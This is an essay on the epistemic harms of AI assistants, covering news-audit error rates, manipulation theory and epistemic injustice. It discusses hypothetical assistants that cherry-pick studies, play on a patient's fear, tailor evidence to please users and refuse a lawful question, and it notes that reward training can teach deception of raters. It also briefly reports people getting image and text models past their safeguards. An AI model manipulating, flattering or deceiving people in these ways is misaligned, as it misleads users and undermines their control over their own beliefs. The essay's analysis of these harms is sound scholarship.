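| Accuracy | Wrong facts, or altered and invented quotations | 20% |
| Context | Missing facts or perspectives that a non-expert needs | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Someone's opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| Editorialising | Value judgements added to a broadcaster's reporting | 6% of answers that used its content |

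45% of answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some kind. The 45% figure, which newspapers and campaigners tend to quote, is too high as an estimate of how often the answers would mislead someone about the news. Sourcing problems contribute most to it, and Gemini accounts for much of them, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for each of the other two assistants. A bad citation does not necessarily give anyone a false belief about the event, though it does make a false belief harder to correct. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems, 20%, is a better estimate, and it varied little among the four assistants, from 18% to 22%.

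Some errors were plain. Weeks after Pope Francis died and Leo XIV succeeded him, three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope, and Copilot did so while also giving the date of his death. Others resembled the one-sided safety summary. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader would infer a share of about 11%, but the share among the events investigated was 86%.

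The study assessed answers, not what readers came to believe. A reader who had watched the new pope's election would have spotted the error. But separate BBC research found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, and the journalists reported that checking a single answer could take hours. The share of answers the journalists rated as having significant accuracy problems ranged from 8% at one broadcaster to 40% at another, which may reflect the language, the available sources or the strictness of the raters. The raters all worked for organisations that want AI companies to treat their journalism better.

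The assistants seemed to be improving. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round, which used answers from December 2024, to 37%, and inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%. Markowska (2026) later reported in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish replication produced similar results. The broadcasters said they wanted to repeat the research regularly, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still campaigning with the 2025 figures in July 2026. Those figures describe systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which companies have since replaced with much stronger ones. Factual errors may well be rarer now, but poor selection may be harder to eliminate. Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits,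 three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

### Trivial truths

If accuracy is good in itself, every truth seems to count equally. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines someone on a beach who scoops up a handful of sand and carefully counts the grains. That person gains a true belief but hardly seems better off for it.

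Besides making the view look silly, this can reverse its verdict on the case it handles best. Suppose the one-sided safety summary describes what five studies found, and the user would otherwise have given each of the five claims a credence of 0.5. After reading it she is certain of all five, and all are true. Her inaccuracy about each claim has fallen by 0.25, or 1.25 in total, while her inaccuracy about whether the supplement is safe has risen by 0.48. If every belief counts equally, the summary made her more accurate overall.

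The natural reply is to weight beliefs by their importance. If we multiply the inaccuracy of each belief by a weight before adding up the results, the summary is harmful once safety counts for more than about 2.6 times as much as a detail about one study. Safety surely does count for that much more, since she asked about the supplement and had no interest in the studies for their own sake. Goldman similarly ties the value of true belief to questions that interest people. A belief about the number of sand grains can then have a weight of nearly zero.

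### False beliefs that serve people well

In *Epistemically flawless false beliefs*, Kate Nolfi (2020) rejects the view's underlying assumption that a false belief is always defective as a belief. She starts from the idea that beliefs work like maps, and that their job is to help us predict the results of our actions so that we can choose well. A good belief is suited to this job. Most beliefs need to be true to do it, just as a subway map needs to show the stops in the right order, but some may do it better by being slightly inaccurate.

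Nolfi's main evidence is research on positive illusions. Someone who slightly overestimates their chances may commit to a difficult project and keep going through setbacks that would have put off a more realistic person. The error offsets their fear of failure, so they choose the action most likely to succeed. Nolfi adds that friendship may require us to give a friend accused of wrongdoing a little more benefit of the doubt than a stranger would.

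A veritist could concede that such beliefs are useful but insist that they are still flawed, just as a welfare theorist can call surgery harmful in one respect and beneficial overall. Nolfi makes the stronger claim that they may not be flawed at all. But she describes the psychological evidence as far from conclusive, and her argument covers only mild distortions in a few areas of life. It does not defend a false belief about a drug or an election result. It also concerns illusions that a healthy mind produces and keeps within bounds, whereas an assistant that overpraised a nervous founder's business plan would have little idea whether she needed encouragement or a warning. So the objection probably shows that the view is false as a universal claim about belief, but it applies to almost none of the answers that people complain about.

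### Who sets the weights

Weighting answers the grains-of-sand objection, but somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose one answer about the minimum wage leaves readers with an inaccuracy of 0.04 about job losses and 0.36 about how much low-paid workers gain, and a second answer does the reverse. Someone who gives jobs three times the weight of pay scores the first answer at 0.48 and the second at 1.12, and thinks the second misleads people badly. Someone with the opposite priorities reverses the scores. These two people can disagree about which answer is more misleading even if they agree on every fact about the economy and about what readers believe.

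Journalists ran into this problem when they rated answers for context, because they had to decide which missing facts a reader needed. Even single words could raise it, as when ChatGPT described some climate measures as "positive steps" and the Dutch broadcaster NOS objected that people who thought the measures inadequate or harmful would not call them positive.

The second view can still settle some cases regardless of anyone's politics. If an answer makes someone less accurate about some things and no more accurate about anything else, as when it names the wrong pope, it is worse on any set of positive weights, and people of every political persuasion can agree that it misled her. When someone asks a narrow question for a clear purpose, that purpose can set the weights, so the assistant's politics need not affect them. Broad questions are harder because any answer of readable length has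 to leave things out, and the user may not know enough to say which omissions would matter to her. We can still use the view to assess how accurate she is on each point, but people with different values will weight the points differently.

### The five sample answers

The user in *the wrong date* has been harmed, which is the clearest departure from the welfare view. Before she asked, she gave that year almost no credence. If she now gives it 0.9, her inaccuracy about it is 0.81. The harm is small because the question matters little to her, but it lasts as long as she holds the belief. *The one-sided safety summary* harms its reader as soon as she becomes more confident than the full evidence supports, even if she never buys the supplement.

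In *The refused question*, the refusal leaves the user's beliefs unchanged, so it misleads her only if she infers that the law is much the same everywhere or that asking about it is improper. Goldman counts ignorance as a shortfall too, and a veritist can say that she is less accurate than she would have been with an answer, but that complaint is about missing information rather than being misled.

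*The two minimum-wage answers* are likely to leave at least one user further from the truth. Suppose the users start with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 that a particular rise would cost jobs, and each answer reinforces its reader's existing view, moving the credences to 0.9 and 0.1. Whichever user is right, their average inaccuracy, measured by squared error, rises from 0.29 to 0.41.

*The frightened patient* is the hardest case for this view. The assistant told her nothing false, and if she now believes the vaccine will benefit her, she is right. A veritist can object if the pressure made her overestimate her risk of dying alone. If her estimate of that risk is also accurate, a veritist has no grounds to object to how the assistant treated her.

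## Harm as manipulation

Suppose the assistant told the frightened patient only true things, her beliefs afterwards were accurate, and the vaccine did her good. Many people would still say the assistant treated her badly, because it used her fear to persuade her instead of helping her think. On the manipulation view, an outcome is bad for someone when the influence that led to it bypassed or exploited their judgement, even if they end up with a true belief and a sensible decision.

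The idea owes much to Immanuel Kant, who argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must never treat people merely as means to our ends. One of his examples is a man who borrows money with a promise to repay it that he knows he can't keep. The lender cannot agree to being used this way, if only because he doesn't know about it. Someone who hears an honest argument, by contrast, can examine and reject it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) cites the bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby, who reports that the standard analysis in her field has permitted rational persuasion in every case, because such persuasion respects people's capacity for reason.

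Kant's argument shows at most that the borrower wrongs the lender. Showing that manipulation also harms its victim requires identifying what the victim loses. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that online manipulation can cost people money, but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy, roughly the ability to make their own decisions for their own reasons. Feinberg's objection that a quality can be good in someone without being good for him has little force here, because most of us already care about making up our own minds.

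### Control over one's own beliefs

Epistemic autonomy is the part of autonomy that concerns belief. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) uses a related term, epistemic agency, for people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. He borrows the example of Claire, who grows up among racists, believes white people are superior, and later learns that no scientific evidence supports this.

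AI could make it harder for Claire to change her mind. A propagandist could use it to target her with racist material. A personalised feed could leave out people who disagree with her, without anyone having planned it. Or a system could keep showing her a correlation between skin colour and success in her society without explaining its causes. In each case, Claire remains free to give up her belief but is less likely to. Coeckelbergh compares this to nudging, as when a supermarket puts organic food where shoppers will see it first but doesn't stop them from buying anything else.

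Only the propagandist is trying to influence Claire's beliefs about race. Whether the feed and the correlation also manipulate her depends on how we define manipulation.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. This clearly separates manipulation from arguments and threats, which are made openly. The target of hidden influence can't allow for it because she doesn't know that anyone is trying to influence her.

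In *(Online) manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2021) argues that the definition is wrong because some manipulation is obvious. He takes one case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, Mike, keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice sees what he is doing, but she feels guilty anyway and cancels. In a case of Klenk's own, a marketing expert who has never planned to have children starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt herself.

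Defenders of the definition can reply that if Janice could not resist the pressure, Mike coerced her, and if she could, she simply acted on a bad reason. This reply is a little too simple, because a guilt trip doesn't feel much like either a threat or an argument.

Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman's trick stops being manipulation as soon as the buyer sees through it. Whether the salesman manipulates anyone then depends on how alert his customers are, and a government might conclude that it should train the customers and leave the salesman alone. This is a serious problem for a definition of manipulation, but it matters less for a theory of harm, because a buyer who spots the trick and walks away has probably kept control of his decision.

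### Misplaced beliefs, desires and emotions

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, and describes manipulation as moving at least one of them away from its ideal setting. Ideally, our beliefs are true, we desire things we have reason to want, and our emotions suit the situation. A liar manipulates belief, a tempter manipulates desire, and a demagogue manipulates anger or fear. This account doesn't require secrecy, so an open guilt trip can count as manipulation.

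However, Noggle judges the levers' settings by the manipulator's own ideals, and Barnhill built the New York case to challenge this. Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty, so by his own standards he is setting her emotions correctly, and on Noggle's account he does not manipulate her. Barnhill prefers to judge the settings by ideals that actually serve the target's interests.

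Another difficulty is that people can manipulate us into better decisions. Suppose your friends know that you plan to drink heavily tonight, and secretly arrange for articles about liver disease to appear in your news feed. You stay sober, and your beliefs and desires are now closer to the ideal. If you found out, you might still feel manipulated.

### Careless influence

On Klenk's own definition, whether an act is manipulative depends on how the manipulator chose the method. You act manipulatively if you use a method to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether it reveals any reasons she may have to do so. The test is whether you would have used the method even if it revealed no such reasons. A salesman who tells a buyer that the car will impress her colleagues is manipulative if he would have said anything that sold the car.

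Well-meant influence can still be manipulation. A parent may know that a tired child has every reason to go to bed, and still use whatever gets the child upstairs. Klenk counts this as manipulation but suspects that it is often permissible, because he uses the word descriptively and leaves open whether manipulation is wrong. He also accepts that much ordinary selling is manipulation in this sense.

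His definition covers manipulative action but, as he acknowledges, does not explain what it is for someone to *be* manipulated. A theory of harm needs to explain that too. A speaker who cares only about winning may happen to give an excellent reason, and the listener may weigh it carefully before she agrees. The speaker has been careless, but it is hard to see how this has damaged her judgement.

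### Three versions of the frightened patient

The case of the frightened patient does not specify whether she noticed the tactic, how afraid she became, or why the assistant brought up dying alone. In the first two versions below, the assistant mentioned it only because frightened people tend to agree.

| What happened | Hidden influence? | Misplaced emotion (Noggle)? | Careless influence (Klenk)? |
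|---|---|---|---|
| She sees what the assistant is doing, but becomes far more afraid than the risk warrants | No | Yes | Yes |
| She does not notice the tactic, and her fear rises only as far as the risk warrants | Yes | No | Yes |
| The assistant openly points out that patients in isolation wards get few visitors, because she has overlooked this reason, and her fear is proportionate | No | No | No |

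The middle version best tests the manipulation view, because her beliefs, desires and fear all end up as they should be. Anyone who still thinks the assistant harmed her has to say that the harm lies in how she came to have them.

The table assumes that we can say how much fear the risk warrants. To apply Noggle's own version, we would need to know how much fear the *assistant* considers appropriate, and it isn't clear that an assistant considers anything appropriate.

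### Manipulation without a manipulator

Philosophers devised these definitions for people. Susser and colleagues require the influence to be intentional, Noggle requires someone with a view about how others should feel, and Klenk requires someone with an aim. But an assistant can pick up a manipulative tactic that nobody at the company intended. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this might happen. Language models learn from novels and web pages in which people manipulate one another, and may imitate that behavior. Developers also train models to win human raters' approval, and an authoritative tone may win approval for a wrong answer by fooling the rater.

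Klenk raises the more radical possibility that if a machine cannot grasp what a reason is, and so cannot aim to reveal one, everything it does to influence us is careless. He wrote this in 2021, before the public had chatbots that could set out the case for and against a vaccine on request. Whether such a system *aims* at anything is still an open question.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing an intention to the system based on what its designers intended, what the product is for, what the user intended, or what effects were foreseeable, as in negligence law. Foreseeable effects seem the most promising basis. If a health service rewarded its assistant for every vaccination booked, the service could have foreseen that the assistant would learn to frighten people into booking, even if nobody wanted that.

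Carroll and colleagues keep intent but redefine it in terms of how a system behaves. They describe manipulation along four axes:

- Incentives: whether influencing people in this way increases the reward the system receives in training.
- Intent: whether we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective.
- Covertness: how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
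- Harm: whether the influence is bad for them.

Intent in this sense doesn't require a conscious mind, and researchers could test for it by changing the circumstances. If the assistant stops mentioning dying alone to patients who are unmoved by it, and tries to make them feel guilty about their grandchildren instead, it is behaving as though the booking were its objective. Carroll and colleagues are reluctant to leave intent out, because a system trying random behaviour during training might accidentally do something covert, harmful and well rewarded. An incentive alone proves little, since a system may never learn to act on it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, also use intent to separate purposeful from incidental manipulation. They treat covertness as a useful proxy that fails for guilt trips.

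The harm axis makes it difficult to explain harm in terms of manipulation. Under the counterfactual definition of harm, which Carroll and colleagues discuss, the frightened patient suffered no overall harm, and the account reduces to the welfare view. If harm instead means damage to autonomy, the definition already assumes that manipulation is harmful. A defender of the manipulation view does better to define manipulation without mentioning harm and then argue separately that it is harmful.

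### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harms, which come from the result of persuasion, from process harms, which come from its manipulative elements. On their account, rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, an assistant might use sound arguments to convince someone to eat more healthily, and she might then develop an eating disorder. The frightened patient, by contrast, suffers process harm but has a good outcome. An assistant that manipulates someone into attacking a neighbour does both kinds of harm.

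Under one definition, text produced by an AI system is manipulative only if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. It must do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and it must also be likely to reduce people's control over their decisions or make those decisions worse. Because the definition depends on likely effects, nobody has to establish what the system or its makers intended.

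El-Sayed and colleagues think that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, so arousing an emotion is not in itself manipulation. A patient who is afraid of a dangerous disease may be thinking clearly. But El-Sayed and colleagues list fearmongering, which means exaggerating or inventing dangers, among the techniques most likely to cause process harm.

The researchers give several reasons for focusing on the process of manipulation rather than its outcomes. Outcomes vary from person to person, as when advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. Outcomes also have many causes, most of which the developer can't observe. A company can search its conversations for attempts to make users doubt their own sanity, but it can't see what happens to those users afterward. The researchers, many of whom work at Google DeepMind, also say they chose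 measures that developers can readily adopt.

They also claim that people agree more about process harms than about some outcome harms. This is true of manipulation in general, which hardly anyone defends, but people agree much less when they have to decide whether a particular answer was manipulative.

### Answers that arrive finished

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* finds harm even in correct answers when they make readers feel they know something they haven't judged for themselves. It calls this feeling Epistemia. A search engine returns a list of documents for the reader to compare, whereas a chatbot searches, selects and explains all at once and delivers one fluent answer, so the reader never has to compare anything. The paper considers the chatbot's successes more dangerous than its mistakes because they make evaluation "optional".

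This argument seems too broad. If an accurate answer harms us whenever it saves us from checking, then most of education is harmful. An encyclopedia article is also fluent and finished, and few readers follow up the references. We take dictionaries, timetables and doctors on trust every day. A reader who could check and decides not to has also used her judgement, even if lazily.

One reply draws on the paper's account of language models. An encyclopedia's editors have already weighed the evidence, so the reader can rely on their judgement. On the paper's account, a language model only continues a text plausibly, producing true and false sentences by the same process, so nobody has weighed the evidence. But this is mainly a complaint about reliability, which the view of harm as being misled already covers. It also has less force against an assistant that finds good sources and reports them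 correctly, although the paper maintains that adding tools for this makes a system more convincing without making it more knowledgeable.

A stronger reply is that people may have less to go on when deciding whether to trust an assistant than when reading an encyclopedia. An encyclopedia mostly covers settled matters, and everyone reads the same article, so other readers may catch its errors. An assistant answers in private and can sound as sure about whether you should leave your husband as about the boiling point of water. It may not show the hesitation that would put you on your guard with a human adviser. *The Ethics of Generative AI* adds that people tend to experience a chatbot's output as if it came from someone with intentions and understanding, even when they know it didn't.

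If a developer rewards a confident tone because users like it, whether or not the evidence supports it, the result is close to careless influence. Some finished answers therefore count as manipulative under the Epistemia argument. The broader worry in that argument, that people will lose the habit of checking, may also be justified, but they could lose it without anyone manipulating them.

### Too vague to apply?

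Carroll and colleagues argue that existing notions of manipulation tend to be too vague to apply or hard to use across fields. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation is difficult to separate from rational persuasion. For example, a fitness coach may cite good research on exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session. Graphic pictures of smoking's effects may tell a smoker nothing new, but it isn't obvious that they manipulate him.

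This vagueness is especially awkward when people with different viewpoints judge the same answer. Someone who thinks the vaccine is vital will consider far more fear appropriate than someone who thinks it unnecessary. Both can apply Noggle's definition faithfully and reach opposite verdicts about whether the answer is manipulative, because they disagree about the vaccine.

Vague terms can still be useful. Courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care without an exact definition of care, and some cases of manipulation are clear too, such as a companion app that threatens to stop talking to a lonely user unless she follows its instructions. People can also check their own consistency by imagining an equally accurate conversation in which the assistant uses the same fear to talk the patient *out of* a vaccine. Anyone who would call that manipulation should be prepared to say the same of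 the original conversation.

The definitions based on hidden and careless influence work better than Noggle's when people disagree about the vaccine's merits. One can judge whether the patient noticed the tactic, or whether the assistant would have used it regardless of her reasons, without settling that disagreement. Neither is easy to measure, though. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may prompt them to say it did.

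### The five sample answers

The manipulation view handles *the frightened patient* better than any other case. If the assistant used her fear only because it worked, and she never noticed, it harmed her by taking part of the decision away from her. The harm is *pro tanto*, so a defender of the view can add that the vaccine was worth it, but he will deny that her good health cancels the complaint or that being right entitled the assistant to frighten her.

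*The one-sided safety summary* is manipulative if the assistant selected the studies to reassure the user. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among the ways a system can distort the setting in which people choose. The omission is also hidden almost by definition, since the user cannot see the omitted studies. Selecting studies for this purpose is manipulative even if the supplement turns out to be safe. If the assistant failed to find the other studies, it misled the user without manipulating her, at least under definitions that require intent.

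*The wrong date* involves no manipulation. The assistant made a mistake, and nothing in the case suggests that it bypassed the user's judgement or exploited a weakness in it.

*The refused question* is also hard to describe as manipulation, because a bare refusal doesn't steer the user towards any belief about abortion law. It would be easier to describe that way if the assistant had worded the refusal to make her ashamed of asking. Otherwise, a defender of this view who thinks the refusal harmed her has to explain the harm in some other way.

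Tailoring an answer to the user is not a problem in itself. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in recommending a train for its speed to someone in a hurry and for its low emissions to someone worried about the climate, because each traveller gets a reason that matters to her. In *The two minimum-wage answers*, however, the users asked what the evidence shows, and their politics have no bearing on that. If the assistant chose each set of studies to please the person asking, it was careless about the users' reasons in Klenk's sense, and neither could tell from the answer that a different user would have received the opposite one.

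## Harm as denial of what people are entitled to know

When a doctor tests a woman for diabetes, she is entitled to know the result. If he keeps it to himself, she has a complaint, even though he hasn't misled her or played on her fears, and even if her blood sugar is normal and she is no worse off for not knowing. On the fourth view, people have claims to certain information and to be taken seriously as people who know things themselves, and denying them either is an injustice. The user in *the refused question* may therefore have a complaint that was not available on the manipulation view.

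### Rights to information

The diabetes example comes from *Systematic epistemic rights violations in the media* (Watson, 2018). The philosopher Lani Watson argues that people have epistemic rights, which are rights to goods such as information, knowledge and truth. She analyses these rights using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's scheme. The patient has a privilege, because she has no duty to remain ignorant of her result. She has a claim, because her doctor must give it to her and must not misinform her. She also has a power to waive the claim if she would rather not know, and an immunity that prevents the doctor from cancelling it. The claim matters most here because it puts a duty on someone else.

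Watson distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. If I am about to phone in a false bomb threat, you may throw my phone in the river. You infringe my property right but don't violate it, because you have a good reason. Similarly, a doctor who misstates a result to prevent a much greater harm infringes the patient's right without violating it, but doing so for amusement would be a violation. Calling something a violation therefore means judging that there was no adequate excuse, and AI developers usually say they have one.

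Watson bases these rights on the value of the person who holds them, as Croce (2023) explains in *Epistemic Rights, Moral Rights, and The Abuse of Perceived Epistemic Authority*. She says that moral norms give the patient a right to information about her blood sugar, and that epistemic norms make it a right to *true* information. Croce objects that nobody would recognise a moral right to a false reading, so the moral right already requires true information and the epistemic norms add nothing. He suggests that the patient has an epistemic right because relevant knowledge makes her better off as a knower, and a moral right partly because the result helps her look after her health. This revision is sensible, but it moves the view closer to the two views that judge an answer by its effect on someone's beliefs or welfare.

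### The OxyContin case

In *With the intent to defraud or mislead*, Watson (2021) applies her account to the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2007 three executives and an affiliate of the drug's maker, Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding it and had to pay $634 million in fines. Purdue had trained its salespeople to tell doctors that the risk of addiction was below 1%. It also advertised that each dose lasted twelve hours, and never published an early study in Puerto Rico in which about half the patients needed another dose sooner.

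Spreading falsehoods and hiding evidence are obvious breaches of duty. Watson adds duties to receive information and to seek it. Purdue failed to take the Puerto Rican results and later warnings seriously, and it ran no trials of the drug at shorter intervals, which would have undermined its advantage over competitors. A company with these duties cannot excuse itself by saying it told customers everything it knew if it deliberately avoided finding out more. The same would apply to a developer that sells an assistant in forty languages but tests its medical answers in only three.

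In *The Right to Know*, a review of Watson's book of the same name, Habgood-Coote (2022) reports Watson's argument that violating people's epistemic rights both injures and insults them. The injuries in this case are plain, since doctors formed false beliefs and patients suffered withdrawal. The insult is presumably that Purdue treated its customers' claim to the truth as less important than sales. A patient whose dose did last twelve hours and who never became addicted escaped the worst of the injury, but Purdue insulted her as much as anyone else.

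Purdue also exploited its standing as an apparent expert on its own drug, which Watson calls the abuse of perceived epistemic authority. Croce thinks her definition covers too much. In one of his examples, Marta draws a financial adviser into talking about investments at a party. He doesn't realise that she knows his job, and she loses money by following his remarks. In another, she trusts a man who employs a financial adviser but knows nothing about finance himself. Croce concludes that a speaker abuses this kind of authority only if he knows that the listener regards him as an authority and the listener has good reason to. The developer of a general-purpose assistant easily meets the first condition, since it knows that people ask its product for medical and legal advice. Whether the second is met depends on the user. Someone who has had many good answers from an assistant has some reason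 to trust the next one, but someone who takes dosage advice from a chatbot playing a pirate is more like Marta in the second example.

### Being believed and being understood

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is mainly about people as sources of knowledge. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a hearer to give someone's word less credibility than it deserves. Fricker's central example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom an all-white jury refuses to believe.

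In hermeneutical injustice, a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in understanding her own experience. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of sexual harassment, a term that did not yet exist. Dunne and Kotsonis recount that Cornell denied her compensation partly because she could not explain why she had left. Not every such gap is unjust. Before germ theory, sick people could not understand what was happening to them either, but not because of prejudice.

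Fricker distinguishes a primary harm from the secondary harms that follow from it. The primary harm is being degraded as a knower, and so, symbolically, as a human being. The hearer treats the speaker as an object to gather information from, as one reads a tree's age from its rings. The secondary harms can be practical, such as a wrongful conviction, or epistemic, as when a person whom nobody believes starts to doubt her own memory. The philosopher Jeremy Wanderer imagines a swimmer who ignores a lifeguard's warning out of prejudice and is killed by a shark. The lifeguard is the victim of the injustice even though the swimmer suffers the practical harm.

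### Wrongs without harms

Fricker's primary harm is hard to tell apart from the wrong itself. Dunne and Kotsonis try to separate them with the case of a woman from a marginalised group who is in a car accident. A white, heterosexual, middle-aged male doctor recommends surgery to fuse her spine. She thinks such men should never be trusted, and she also knows from years of living with scoliosis that the straighter posture would not be worth the pain. She gives his opinion little weight and declines. Dunne and Kotsonis think she has wronged him as a giver of knowledge without harming him, because he can still learn, teach and be believed as much as before. In their example, the hospital's director is impressed by his efforts to persuade her and promotes him to chief surgeon, so more people listen to him than ever.

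Fricker defines the primary harm as being treated as an object, which can happen without prejudice. In her example, Matilda has told so many lies that people no longer believe her. Their disbelief harms her in Fricker's sense but doesn't wrong her, because they have good reason for it. By the same standard, the patient did harm the doctor. Dunne and Kotsonis reply that being treated as an object is the wrong rather than the harm, and that harm requires damage to someone's powers as a knower. Their position is consistent, but it replaces Fricker's definition of harm with another one.

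Matilda's case is also evidence against Dunne and Kotsonis's second claim, that an epistemic injustice never harms someone as a knower without wronging her. They test this claim with Meera, who volunteers to speak for people of her nationality and whose audience can then see her only as a spokesperson. They conclude that somebody has still wronged her, even if it was Meera herself.

Cases in which someone is given too much credibility show more convincingly that a person can be wronged without being harmed. In an example from the philosopher Emmalon Davis, people treat someone from China as a computer expert because of a stereotype. Davis thinks this harms her by excluding her as an individual, since anyone else from China would have done as well. But suppose nobody consults her, and a colleague merely assumes that she would be the person to ask, without her ever finding out. Or suppose a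 man gives extra weight to a queer coworker's remarks about polyamory because he thinks queer people are promiscuous, and the coworker happens to know a lot about it. Both colleagues are prejudiced in a way that seems to wrong someone, but neither has silenced that person or made their life worse.

A more radical conclusion is that there is no primary epistemic harm. A harm has to make someone worse off in some respect that matters, most plausibly their well-being. A hedonist cannot count a slight as a harm if the victim never notices it. A desire theorist has difficulty too, because people sometimes hope to be disbelieved. A man who feels honour-bound to confess something might be relieved when his listeners, out of prejudice, dismiss it. They have wronged him, but they have also given him what he wanted. Only a few objective lists of what is good for us would include being believed to the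 proper degree. Yet we can be more confident that the jury wronged Tom Robinson than that any of these theories is true, so the injustice cannot depend on which of them is right.

This argument does not deny that secondary harms are real, and it leaves open what makes such wrongs distinctively epistemic. If it succeeds, the fourth view is strongest as an account of wrongs. A person could then complain that an assistant's developer owed her an answer (the wrong, or "insult" in Watson's terms) without proving that its absence set her back (the harm, or "injury").

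### Injustice in generative AI

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) applies Fricker's ideas to systems that produce text and images, and describes four kinds of injustice.

In what Kay and colleagues call amplified testimonial injustice, a system repeats prejudiced accounts from its training data, and people believe it over those whom the accounts discredit. In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write up 100 known falsehoods, and it complied with 80 of the requests. Two months later, GPT-4 complied with all 100. One text denied the abuse of Uyghurs in Chinese internment camps. Another claimed that the grieving parents of children killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting were paid actors. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the testers had asked for falsehoods, and OpenAI has since replaced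 both models, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. But the examples show that someone other than the user may have grounds for complaint. The Parkland parents have to live with the story's circulation even if the person who requested it doesn't believe it.

Manipulative testimonial injustice occurs when people deliberately use AI to discredit others. Users of the forum 4chan shared instructions for getting Microsoft's Bing Image Creator to produce white supremacist images, and the investigative group Bellingcat showed that the method worked. The existence of fakes can also discredit real evidence. A congressional candidate in Missouri claimed that the video of police killing George Floyd was a deepfake.

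Generative hermeneutical ignorance occurs when a system misrepresents people because it lacks the cultural understanding to portray them properly. The example is a set of Midjourney images of group selfies from different periods of history, in which Native Americans and Japanese warriors have the same broad American smile and Spanish conquistadors grin beside the Aztecs. This evidence is thin because it comes from one blogger's post about one slideshow, and a silly picture may not wrong anyone. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, makes the larger claim that language models may gradually erase non-Western concepts. Supporting that claim would require evidence about what happens when many people get similar answers.

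### Unequal access across languages

The fourth kind, hermeneutical access injustice, comes closest to denying people what they are entitled to know. It occurs when a system gives some people worse access to information because of who they are. Kay and colleagues cite research in which African American users had trouble controlling voice-activated devices unless they changed how they spoke.

Their main example is that a model can give different answers in different languages. In 2023 the researchers Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5 about the casualties of particular airstrikes. For a strike on alleged members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, the model gave lower average death tolls in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli strikes it gave higher tolls in Arabic than in Hebrew, and in one case it was more likely to deny in Hebrew that the strike had happened.

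Kay and colleagues present this as an injustice to speakers of languages that developers have neglected, but that description does not fit very well. If the lower figures were wrong, Turkish and Hebrew speakers got the worse information, and they belong to the more powerful side in each conflict. The Kurds and Palestinians had a different complaint, that the model understated their losses to the public that most needed to hear about them. If the higher figures were wrong, the positions were reversed. A discrepancy shows that somebody received a false number, but we cannot tell who without knowing the true one.

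In a simpler case, a Kurmanji speaker asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets a vaguer answer than an English speaker would. Her complaint is that she has been given less than her share of information. Unlike Carmita Wood, she has the concepts to understand her situation, and no one need be prejudiced against her, since there may just be little Kurmanji text to train on. Dunne and Kotsonis note that Fricker's 2007 account left out unfair distribution of this sort. Watson's more suitable term for the unfair distribution of goods such as knowledge and information is informational injustice. Whether the Kurmanji speaker's share is unfair depends partly on what it would cost the developer to do better. At the least, a company that knows its medical answers are worse in Kurmanji could warn users.

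### What a private company owes

A private company can have duties about information. Watson argues that people in democracies have a claim to accurate and informative coverage from large media organisations, because they need it to make informed decisions when they vote. Many of these organisations are privately owned. Her main example is the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union. Before the vote, newspapers repeated the claim that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week. The figure ignored a rebate that was deducted before Britain paid. In a survey shortly before the referendum, 47% of respondents thought the claim was true.

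If voters come to rely on assistants as they once relied on newspapers, the developers plausibly take on a similar duty. A newspaper's duty is mostly to be accurate in what it prints and to include what readers need to understand it. It doesn't owe each reader an article on any subject she chooses, so the analogy supports a right to accuracy when an assistant answers much better than it supports a right to have any question answered.

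Stronger duties to inform people usually come from a particular relationship with them. The doctor has such a duty because he or she ordered the blood test, and Purdue had one because it made the pill. By the same reasoning, a developer owes its users information about its own product. For example, it should tell them if it knows that its assistant often gets children's doses wrong, or if it has instructed the assistant to favour one political party.

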